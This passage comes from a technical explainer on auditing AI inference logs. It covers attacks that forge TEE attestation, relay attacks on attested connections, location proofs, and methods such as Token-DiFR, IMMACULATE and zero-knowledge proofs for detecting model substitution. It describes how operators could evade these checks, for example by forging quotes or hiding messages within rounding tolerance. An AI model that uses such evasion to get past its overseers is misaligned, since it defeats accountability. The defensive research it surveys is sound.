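| Known software in an isolated environment signed it | Nothing, because the operator can put any measurements in a quote |
| GPU G is genuine and served that environment | GPU G is genuine, but may not have served it |
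| Model M computed this response | Nothing, if the argument depends on which software ran |
| The log omits nothing | Attestation alone never showed this, and counters or ledgers in the operator's own TEEs no longer help |

The result on AMD's CPUs is a separate problem for inference logs. The receipt key is also a signing key in a CVM's memory, so an operator might extract it without needing the attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues attacked a different signature algorithm from the one in Tsyrulnikov's format, so their result doesn't show that the same attack would work there. But it would be unwise to assume that the receipt key is safe from someone with physical access to the machine.

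Fabricked, an attack published in 2026, exploits start-up firmware that the cloud host controls and lets the host forge AMD attestation reports. Unlike some other recent attacks, it doesn't require physical access to the hardware, so locking the server room wouldn't stop it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*, AMD's threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted. AMD therefore can't exclude the attack from its threat model as it excludes TEE.fail.

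### Who guards the server

Vendors respond to physical attacks by saying that servers belong in data centres, where guards and locked doors keep attackers away. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it. If the chip is secure only when the party running it behaves well, that separation is incomplete. How much this matters depends on who is relying on the log.

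A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider is fairly well protected against physical attacks by the operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. The survey was written by a developer at Ritual, a company building a decentralised network that uses TEEs. An attack by staff would need several people to keep quiet, and exposure could harm the provider far more than the attack benefited it. The developer also reports that the physical attack TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so security depends almost entirely on keeping people away from the servers.

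The AI operator's customers are in a weaker position because they have no contract with the cloud provider, and an ordinary quote doesn't show where the machine is. The Ritual developer points out that Google publishes the start-up firmware for its CVMs, so anyone with a suitable Intel server could run it at home and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations do include the provider's signature.

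The vendors' answer fails completely in a decentralised network of anonymous hosts, where anyone can join by presenting a valid attestation and hosts keep the machines wherever they like. WireTap advised such networks to require permission as well as a valid attestation before trusting a new member. According to the Ritual developer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

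A regulator knows who the operator is and where it is located, and the data centre may be very well guarded, but the guards work for the operator. The vendors' answer therefore relies on the operator to protect evidence about its own conduct. The regulator could require the servers to be in a building run by an independent company, or inspect them and fit tamper-evident seals. Either measure might work, but trust in the log would then depend on people checking the building as well as on cryptography.

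### A genuine machine at the wrong end of the connection

Even if nobody has opened the server, a customer can check one machine's attestation and send the request to another machine. This can happen with attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The customer's software checks the machine's evidence while setting up the encrypted connection, then assumes the connection ends inside that machine.

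IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines two attacks on this assumption. In a diversion attack, someone with a stolen attestation key from any machine in the world redirects a connection meant for a particular provider to a compromised machine. TEE.fail and similar attacks can supply such a key. In a relay attack, the attacker passes the customer's attestation request to a genuine machine and presents that machine's evidence as their own. This requires only the secret or other data that is supposed to tie the evidence to the connection, not an attestation key.

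Suppose the operator puts an ordinary server between the customer and the attested machine:

1. The ordinary server opens its own attested connection to the genuine machine.
2. The customer connects to the ordinary server and asks for evidence.
3. The ordinary server forwards the genuine machine's evidence, which passes every check.
4. The customer sends request 1042 to the ordinary server, which can read it and decide what to do with it.

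Whether attestation prevents a customer's connection from being diverted to another server depends on what the evidence commits to. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) formally analyses two designs, one from Intel and one proposed to the IETF, that replace TLS's usual server certificate with attestation evidence. The customer then learns what software a server runs but not which server it is, so the connection can be diverted.

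According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Sardar tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection, and none prevented a relay attack. Affected products included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, from the security company Edgeless Systems.

The response was quick. In July, a consortium's implementation was archived, the original proposal's authors withdrew it, and Edgeless Systems issued a high-severity advisory, according to a timeline in an IETF draft (2026). According to a September version of the draft (IETF, 2026), the replacement proposal has the same weakness because the value that ties the evidence to the connection contains no secret shared by the two ends.

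In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a talk on the same research, Sardar suggests that checks made only during connection setup may never be enough. The proposed alternative, still undergoing formal analysis, is to attest the machine after the connection is established, when both ends share a secret that the evidence can include.

*TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way for organisations to vouch for their machines, gives a more favourable assessment of existing designs. It argues that a robust design puts a digest of the server's certificate in the quote, and that under its assumptions an attacker would then need a physical attack to get the certificate's private key. CENSUS's test on Google Cloud used this kind of binding. The disagreement seems to be partly about whether the attacker can obtain keys, and an operator with physical access may well be able to obtain them.

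*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the receiving end of the current connection without changes to the application or its certificates. The researchers tested it on confidential virtual machines from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon, so an operator using Intel or AMD servers would need to test it on those servers.

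Inference receipts give customers some protection against relays. The server in the middle doesn't have the receipt key, so it can't sign its own answer. If it changes the request before forwarding it, the digest in the receipt won't match what the customer sent. But the customer has to check the receipt and confirm that the quote commits to the key that signed it. Even then, the middle server could have read everything. Receipts don't help against an operator who can forge quotes.

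### Proof that a machine is in a data centre

If physical security depends on the building, the auditor needs evidence of which building the machine is in. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds a second source of evidence. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that records start-up measurements and signs them. In DCEA, the cloud provider issues the certificate for this chip, and the verifier does the following:

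1. Check the CPU's quote against Intel's root key, and the TPM's signed measurements against the cloud provider's.
2. Confirm that both describe the same start-up, by comparing the measurements that appear in both.
3. Confirm that the quote contains a digest of the TPM's key, so the operator can't combine evidence from two machines.
4. Require both answers quickly, because forwarding a challenge to a distant machine takes time.

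Rezabek and colleagues built this on Intel servers in Google Cloud. They proved, in a formal model, that it works even if all the host's software is malicious. It doesn't work on AMD's current CVMs, which lack the registers needed for the comparison in the second step.

The proof relies on an honest data centre. Rezabek and colleagues treat it as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" that would lose more through a scandal than it could gain by cheating. This assumption is plausible when an AI start-up rents servers from Google. When Google runs its own model on its own servers, the operator and the third party are the same company, so DCEA gives a regulator little protection against physical attacks.

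Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is simpler. Each Intel platform has an identifier that appears in its quotes. The owner, or someone vouching for the owner, signs a statement that the platform with that identifier belongs to a named company. The verifier checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the quote. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool for extracting the identifiers. The Ritual developer knew of no equivalent for AMD.

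An endorsement can remain valid after the facts it describes have changed. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, write that the format has no built-in way to revoke endorsements and that Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default. They advise owners to choose shorter periods. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach write in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data centre operator could therefore move an endorsed machine elsewhere, and its evidence would keep passing until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records.

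An endorsement is also of limited use to a regulator. It would show that the operator owns the machine that signed entry 1042, but the regulator probably knew that already, and the operator's ownership is the reason for concern.

Lists of approved machines are more useful because the regulator can compile them. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that each Intel platform has its own key, so one theft compromises only one CPU's identity. But a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel CPU can't distinguish a quote signed with the stolen key from a legitimate one, so one stolen key is enough to deceive it anywhere. If the verifier accepts only 500 listed CPUs, a key stolen from any other CPU won't deceive it.

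Someone still has to inspect the machines before listing them. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends witnesses to confirm that specific hardware is under a given provider's control. The Ritual developer considers this hard to scale and notes that the alliance's public register can't yet be searched. But visiting every server hall may be more practical for a treaty covering a few large sites than for an open network. The operator could still attack a machine after the visit, so the inspector would also need seals or repeat visits.

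### Measuring distance and timing

A verifier can also estimate a machine's location without the owner's cooperation in signing anything. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 km per second. If a reply arrives after *t* seconds, the machine can be at most this far away:

*distance* = ½ × *t* × 200,000 km/s

A reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the machine within 79 km. Several measurements from known places narrow the area further.

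Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented GPUs. With 168 measuring points around the world, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tested. In another test, they measured from the rented machine to 30 fixed points. The tightest limit was 3,168 km, and a false location in Reykjavik passed along with the true one in Sofia.

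A host can delay its replies to seem farther away, but can't make them arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that something is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show where the host is. The operator could also place a small relay at the approved site and keep the GPU elsewhere. Even a correct location doesn't show who has access to the machine, since an area extending 44 km in every direction can include both a guarded data centre and many unguarded buildings.

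Alpay and Alpay try to rule out relays by fingerprinting the GPU. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. On one GPU under full load for six hours, these times typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. A classifier matched every measurement from two GPUs to the correct GPU.

The two GPUs tested, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, are different products with different numbers of processing units, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge. The result shows that the method can distinguish these two models, but not that it can distinguish GPU G from another H100. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others for that claim. The method could still expose an operator who bills for one type of GPU and uses another.

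The fingerprint is better suited to customers who rent a whole GPU and can run the program themselves. With an inference log, the operator would normally run the program. Unlike an attestation key, a timing pattern isn't secret, so a dishonest operator could record GPU G's pattern once and keep reporting the same numbers with a little noise added. Alpay and Alpay consider vendor attestation the stronger method where the hardware supports it.

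### Revocation and records already signed

When a manufacturer revokes the certificate for a stolen key, verifiers should reject new evidence from that device. Signatures on existing log entries remain mathematically valid, so the auditor has to decide how much to trust those entries.

Suppose the entry is from March and the manufacturer revokes the CPU's certificate in June:

| What the auditor can establish | Value of the March entry |
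|---|---|
| An independent log received the entry in March, and the theft happened later | The same as before |
| An independent log received it in March, but nobody knows when the theft happened | Doubtful |
| The entry first appeared after the theft | Almost none, because the thief could have backdated it |

An operator who sends records to an outside log promptly therefore protects honest entries against a later theft.

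This works reasonably well when the thief is an outsider and someone notices. When the operator takes the key from its own machine, there may be no intrusion to reveal the theft or when it happened. The operator has no reason to report it, and the forged quotes look genuine, so the manufacturer may never revoke the key.

The manufacturer also cannot solve the problem by revoking everything vulnerable. It handles an ordinary software flaw by releasing a fix and telling verifiers to reject older versions. TEE.fail has no fix, so verifiers have no safe version to require, and revoking every affected CPU would disable confidential computing on most of Intel's recent servers.

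An owner who suspects a theft can reset an Intel platform to its factory state, which gives it a new identifier. The old endorsement no longer matches new quotes, and forgeries under the old identity fail if verifiers accept only current endorsements. But genuine quotes from before the reset also have the old identifier, so the auditor of entry 1042 would need the endorsement that was valid in March. Bronk and colleagues' format lets the auditor check whether an endorsement was valid on a given date, but this works only if someone kept a copy of the old endorsement.

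### Evidence from two vendors

Requiring evidence from two manufacturers may not force an attacker to defeat both. Entry 1042 already has some evidence from both, since Intel's key supports the CPU's quote and NVIDIA's key supports GPU G's report. In TEE.fail, the researchers broke one vendor's protection and used the other's evidence from another machine.

The operator could instead process the same request on two separate servers, one with an Intel CPU and one with an AMD CPU, and record both results, so that a flaw in only one company's product would affect only one record. An operator who owns both servers could probably still compromise both, because Chuang and colleagues attacked both companies' CPUs through the same connection to memory.

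Two systems provide much better evidence if different parties own them. The Ritual developer notes that if several operators do the same work, one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. But this weakens privacy, because every additional operator that sees the prompt could leak it. Comparing results from language models is also complicated, for reasons covered in the next section.

A second vendor gives the most protection when the auditor suspects the first. Nertney (2023) states that NVIDIA destroys all copies of a GPU's private identity key except the one in the chip, but nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm this from an attestation report. Even if it is true, NVIDIA could use its root key to certify a device that doesn't exist, and Intel has a similar power over its platforms' keys, as CENSUS pointed out.

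Ordinary customers can probably accept this risk, because a chip company caught forging evidence would lose much of its business. A treaty inspector may not be able to, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. The Ritual developer argues that the US government could secretly compel a CPU vendor to hand over its keys, though the developer calls this speculative and it would work only if the vendor had kept them. Even so, an inspector from a rival state would be unlikely to accept a log whose authenticity depended on the US government not having the keys.

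Some researchers want to remove this dependence with open chip designs that outsiders can inspect, and with keys derived from tiny physical variations in each chip, so that the manufacturer never has to store the keys. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach see this as the likely direction for reducing the need to trust manufacturers. These changes won't help with logs that operators are keeping now. The Ritual developer describes the work as a set of research programmes lasting several years, with a four-year plan for the signing chip alone.

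## Checking the computation without trusting the hardware

An operator who has extracted a CPU's attestation key can forge the quote behind entry 1042, but can't change what model M computes. The weights, the request and the random numbers used for sampling almost completely determine the response. An auditor can therefore check the response itself without relying on any chip vendor's keys.

There are three ways to check a computation without trusting the hardware that ran it: run the model again, compare a compact trace of values from inside the model, or require a cryptographic proof.

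| | Running the model again | Comparing traces | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator logs | Input and output tokens, settings, random seed | Tokens and a short trace for each | Request, response and a digest of the weights |
| Who needs the weights | The auditor | The auditor, or only the operator if it can prove the comparison | Only the operator |
| Main cost | One extra pass over each audited answer | Storage for every token, plus a pass over each audited answer | Seconds to many minutes per proof |
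| Detects another model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detects lower precision | Yes, with enough tokens | Yes, often with few tokens | Yes, if the proof fixes the precision |
| Detects altered sampling | Yes, with the seed | Not from internal values alone | Only if the proof includes sampling |

### Why the same request gets different answers

Resending request 1042 to model M and comparing the responses is an obvious but unreliable check, because the responses often differ even if the software always picks the most likely token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same input through a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs.

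The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits:

- (1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 both times.
- 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds up to 1010.

A GPU adds long lists of numbers for every token, in an order that depends on how it divides the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives a small example. With one request, a GPU may split four numbers between two of its processing units and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, both units already have enough work, so one unit adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. The GPU programs that make this choice are called kernels, but they are unrelated to operating system kernels.

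Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a GPU produces identical bits every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication. However, the number of other requests in the batch changes, and the lab concludes, in a passage quoted by Willison, that this varying load is the main reason nearly all services give inconsistent answers.

The rounding differences are tiny and rarely change a token, but one changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. An auditor who required identical text would therefore accuse honest operators.

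### Making inference repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on these kernels in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. If an operator used this mode, an auditor with the same set-up could require an exact match.

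However, the mode is slow. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of them needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Two newer methods keep the fast kernels. LLM-42 generates tokens normally, rechecks them in fixed-size groups and regenerates the text from the first mismatch. More than half of requests needed no regeneration. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size while generating the response. One generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

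CoRun's guarantee holds only between runs with the same weights, settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs. An auditor with a different type of GPU would still have to allow for small differences.

### Recomputing an answer token by token

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, allows for these differences. The auditor feeds the logged request and response through the model, rather than generating a new response, and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position given the logged tokens before it. A mismatch at one position therefore doesn't affect the comparison at later positions.

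The method relies on how serving software picks tokens at random. The model gives each possible token *i* a raw score, or logit, *ℓ*ᵢ. The software adds random noise *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and chooses the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

The noise comes from a seed, so an auditor with the seed can reproduce it exactly. The auditor then subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total. Suppose the highest total is 7.31, for the token "safe". If the logged token is "fine", with a total of 7.30, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. Rounding would be a poor explanation if the logged token were "unsafe", with a total of 3.20, because the gap would be 4.11.

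In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For two models with 8 billion parameters, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect weights stored at 4-bit precision or a wrong seed. It took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the KV cache, the intermediate values that a model keeps from earlier tokens. An auditor could detect a heavily compressed model from one long answer, but would usually have to combine several answers to detect the compressed cache, so that result would apply to the service rather than to entry 1042.

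The check takes fairly little computing time because a model processes existing text about three to five times faster than it generates new text. The operator does no extra computation but has to log the exact tokens, sampling settings and seed. An operator who can choose the seed freely could try several and keep the answer it prefers, so deriving the seed from a nonce the customer chooses would be safer.

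The auditor also needs the weights, so anyone can check a public model this way, but a customer of a service with secret weights can't. The operator of such a service could check its own traffic, or let a regulator run the check on a machine that both sides trust.

An auditor doesn't need the seed if they send requests at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. This works today with public models and would expose an honest mistake, but a dishonest operator could use the right model only for temperature-zero requests.

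### What fits inside the tolerance

The auditor sets the tolerance by running the approved model honestly and measuring how much the results vary. Accepting more kinds of hardware and software widens the tolerance, which lets a dishonest operator hide more.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. When they accepted both A100 and H200 GPUs, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely candidates. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected both problems.

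Honestly running the same model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM also produced gaps about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, a known shortcut. No statistical test can show whether that difference is acceptable, so the customer and the operator have to agree in advance on whether it is.

When two tokens are almost tied, a dishonest operator could choose either without exceeding the tolerance. This gives the operator little control over the meaning of an answer, but might be enough to hide a message in the text. Changing one important word would usually leave a large gap at a single position, which could be lost in an average over the whole answer. For a single entry such as 1042, the auditor should therefore check the largest gap as well as the average.

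### Fingerprints of internal values

Two models can produce the same token through different computations, so matching tokens are weak evidence of how the model computed them. The activations, the values that pass between a model's layers, are much stronger evidence, but storing all of them would take too much space because each token has thousands per layer.

Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR compresses a list of activations into a few numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. The operator stores these numbers as a fingerprint. The auditor later runs the model on the logged text, compresses the activations with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights.

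Detecting an 8-bit cache very reliably took less than half a byte of fingerprint per token when the operator and the auditor used the same type of GPU. When one used an A100 and the other an H200, it took up to 30 bytes per token for the mixture-of-experts model.

Activation fingerprints can't show that the model wrote the text. An operator could write any answer by hand, run model M on it and record valid fingerprints. This requires running M, which defeats the purpose of substituting a cheaper model, so fingerprints are still good evidence against an operator who wants to save money. They are poor evidence against one who wants to change what the model says, though checking the sampling with Token-DiFR as well removes much of this weakness.

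### IMMACULATE

The methods above are difficult to use with secret weights. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose a way for the operator to make the comparison and prove the result without revealing the model:

1. The operator publishes a digest of the model at full precision.
2. For each request, the server records the logits behind every choice of token or expert. It returns a digest of them with the response.
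3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and reveals its identity only after receiving the responses.
4. The operator runs the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices as the original run.
5. The operator proves that the recorded logits led to the response, and reveals how far they were from the full-precision ones.

Forcing the same choices prevents one changed token from sending the two runs in different directions. At each step, the distance between the two sets of token probabilities, *p* and *q*, can be measured as:

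*distance* = ½ × Σ|*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

A distance of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability has moved to other tokens. The auditor flags a response if too many of its tokens exceed a chosen distance. Guo and colleagues treated 16-bit precision as honest and tested two kinds of cheating:

| Claimed model | What ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | Same model, 16-bit | 0.017% | – |
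| LLaMA3-70B | Same model, 8-bit | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, 16-bit | 0.17% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, 8-bit | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

The thresholds are strict to avoid false accusations. Guo and colleagues estimate that the rate of false alarms is below 1 in 100,000 responses. They had only a few thousand responses, too few to measure such a low rate directly, so they used a statistical model of rare events.

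Guo and colleagues assume that the operator cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't recognise the auditor's requests. They exclude attacks that cost more than honest service. These assumptions suit a customer who suspects the operator of substituting a cheaper model, but not a regulator who suspects it of changing one important answer.

IMMACULATE is also meant to detect operators who bill for tokens the model never generated. Guo and colleagues show mathematically that this counts as a form of model substitution, but they didn't test this case, so the detection rates in the table may not apply to it.

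Recording the logits reduced throughput by 1% or less. It takes about 1 KB of storage per token even for the largest open models, so a service that generates a billion tokens a day would store about 1 TB a day. The operator can delete the data after an agreed period if nobody requests an audit.

Guo and colleagues' prototype produces its proofs in an Intel TEE, although they describe the framework as needing no trusted hardware. An operator who had extracted the CPU's keys, as in TEE.fail, could forge the proofs. Using the TEE also made the audited computation 400 to 900 times slower than ordinary GPU inference. The design could use a purely mathematical proof instead, which would remove the dependence on Intel but require even more computation.

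### VeriAttn

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* describes VeriAttn, a system that removes the need to trust the GPU but still relies on trusted CPU hardware. A program in an attested CPU environment sends work to an ordinary GPU and checks the results before using them. The GPU needs no confidential mode or attestation.

The check is useful only if it takes less work than the computation. Suppose the GPU multiplies two large matrices, **A** and **B**, and returns **C**. The CPU chooses a secret random vector **w** and tests whether:

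**A**(**Bw**) = **Cw**

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing **AB** takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million. The GPU has no access to **w**, so it can't tailor a wrong answer to pass. Because of rounding, VeriAttn accepts small differences, up to twice the largest one observed in honest runs.

Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, also uses exponentials, which this test can't check. VeriAttn checks them with logarithms instead. Suppose the GPU has to compute e¹ and e², and the CPU's secret multipliers are 3 and 5. The CPU raises the GPU's first result to the power of 3 and its second to the power of 5, multiplies the two powers together and takes the natural logarithm. The answer should be 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13.

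The checks were about 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the same work on the CPU. In tests on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn was also much faster than two other ways of protecting the computation:

| Compared with | Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | Time per token, 10,000-token output |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method that splits work between CPU and GPU | 2.60–3.38 times faster | 3.86–5.42 times faster |
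| Running the protected computation entirely in the CPU environment | 3.14–5.19 times faster | 2.21–3.15 times faster |

None of these comparisons was with an unprotected GPU, so they don't show how much VeriAttn would slow down an ordinary service.

The researchers also corrupted the GPU's results in 1,000 trials of each check. VeriAttn detected every corruption and rejected none of the honest results. The changes were random and fairly large, at least 0.01 per altered value. The trials didn't test an attacker who knew the tolerance and tried to stay below it.

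With VeriAttn, the auditor of entry 1042 wouldn't have to worry about a tampered GPU. But the auditor would still have to trust the CPU's attestation and the program that chose the weights, because the checks happen during inference and an outsider can't repeat them from the log.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the weights, that a response came from a model with a published digest. The proof requires no trusted hardware and anyone can check it, but it is difficult to produce.

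Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, after 986 seconds of preparation. They repeat an estimate that the proof for a 2,000-token response would take about 18 days. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes a separate proof for each token. An operator could instead prove a single pass over the finished response, similar to the pass the auditor runs in Token-DiFR.

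Proofs are getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves steps of training rather than inference, but many of the operations are the same. For 512 tokens, proving the operations it covers took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. Generating proofs is fast enough for occasional audits but far too slow for every request.

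Another approach is to prove each layer separately on different machines, so the total time depends mainly on the slowest layer. *NanoZK* (2026) does this and reports proofs of about 7 KB per layer for models up to 768 values wide, whereas Llama-2-7B is 4,096 wide.

According to Guo and colleagues, existing proof systems for language models also require integer arithmetic, while GPUs normally run these models in floating point. Unless the operator serves the integer version of the model, the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one that produced the response, and the auditor must again allow for small differences between the two.

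*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The operator arranges all the model's activations in a Merkle tree and sends the auditor the root. The auditor then picks a random path from the output back to the input. For each value on the path, the operator reveals the weights and earlier values that produced it, and the auditor recomputes it. The auditor needs only a digest of the weights, and producing the proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

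In the tests, this method distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, and several attempts to forge a set of activations failed. But if an operator alters a single value in a layer of 4,096, one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching the change, so the auditor would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance. The method also reveals some of the weights at every audit, so an operator with a secret model might refuse it. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to hide the weights but haven't built them.

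### When only the text is available

If the operator logged neither seeds nor fingerprints, the auditor can still test the text statistically. *API-TAIL* measures how surprising each response would be if the claimed model had written it. It first adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, because an honest operator's settings affect all the responses. It then counts the responses that remain very surprising.

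An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but no cooperation from the operator.

The audit's detection rate depends heavily on which model is substituted. With ordinary user settings, the audit always detected a service that sent 10% of requests to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of Qwen3.8-27B. When the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform, the audit never detected substitution at 10% of requests and detected it in only 7% of audits at 25%. An operator who quietly kept an old version in service might therefore pass.

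Fingerprinting by behaviour has a similar weakness. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) identifies models by asking them to generate random values, because each model has its own biases. But it cites a study in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass such tests, and a dishonest operator could do the same.

### How many answers to check

An auditor doesn't need to check every entry. Suppose the operator substitutes a share *f* of the answers, and an audit of a substituted answer detects it with probability *d*. The chance that *n* random audits detect at least one is:

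1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

If the operator substitutes 1% of answers and each audit is perfect, 300 audits have about a 95% chance of finding one. The number depends on *f* and *d* but hardly at all on the size of the log, so 300 audits work as well for a billion entries as for a million. A useful approximation for 95% is 3 ÷ (*fd*):

| Share substituted (*f*) | Detection per audit (*d*) | Audits for a 95% chance |
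|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 10% | 1.3% | 2,303 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 23,043 |

The value of 1.3% is IMMACULATE's lowest detection rate for 8-bit precision.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If 1% of honest answers also fail the check, 300 audits of an operator who substitutes 1% of answers would flag about three substituted answers and three honest ones. The auditor would need stronger evidence, such as activation fingerprints, to tell them apart.

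Guo and colleagues deal with this by failing an operator only when at least four of 3,000 daily audits flag a response. If the operator cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of a cheated response has a 1% chance of detecting it, the operator has at least a 30% chance of failing on any given day. Its chance of passing every day for a month is at most about 1 in 40,000. An honest operator has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of failing on a given day.

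Random audits are likely to catch an operator who cheats routinely, but they will probably miss a single substitution. If the operator substituted only the answer to request 1042 in a log of a million entries, 300 random audits would have a 0.03% chance of including it. An auditor who cares about that entry has to check it directly.

### Joining the recheck to the signed record

Without a signed record, an operator could pass a recheck by changing the evidence. Suppose a small model answered request 1042 in March. When the auditor asks about it in June, the operator runs model M, gets a good answer and presents it as the original. Every check of the computation succeeds because M produced that answer.

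The receipt prevents this if the operator has to send it to an outside log soon after the inference. Its digests then fix the request and response that the operator will later have to defend. For a recheck, the record also needs digests of the exact tokens, the settings, the seed and any fingerprints or logits. The auditor can then proceed as follows:

1. Wait until the outside log has published its root for the period.
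2. Choose entries with a random value that nobody could have known before then.
3. Ask the operator for the data behind each entry and compare them with the digests.
4. Run the check, and treat missing data as a failure.

The auditor should choose which entries to check only after the operator has committed to the log, because an operator who knew the selection in advance could use the right model for those entries alone. Even then, the sample can't include requests that were never logged.

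When the auditor chooses requests from the log, the operator can't treat the auditor differently from a customer, as it could with IMMACULATE's test requests. But the auditor has to read real customers' prompts. Test requests avoid this, so an auditor might use them routinely and ask for customers' data only for a specific reason.

If entry 1042 has a valid signature and attestation but fails the recheck, the auditor knows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that the operator cheated. The server may have loaded an adapter that the log omits, rounded the weights differently or had a memory error. The signature still prevents the operator from denying that it issued the record. If the recheck succeeds, the auditor has evidence about model M that holds even if the attestation key was stolen, but still doesn't know which GPU did the work or when.

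Rechecks also become harder as time passes. In a few years, the operator may have replaced its H100s and updated its serving software several times, and the auditor would need a wider tolerance to allow for the differences. An operator who expects late audits should therefore keep the old weights and software, as well as a set of honest test runs from the original hardware, so that the auditor can measure how much variation was normal at the time.
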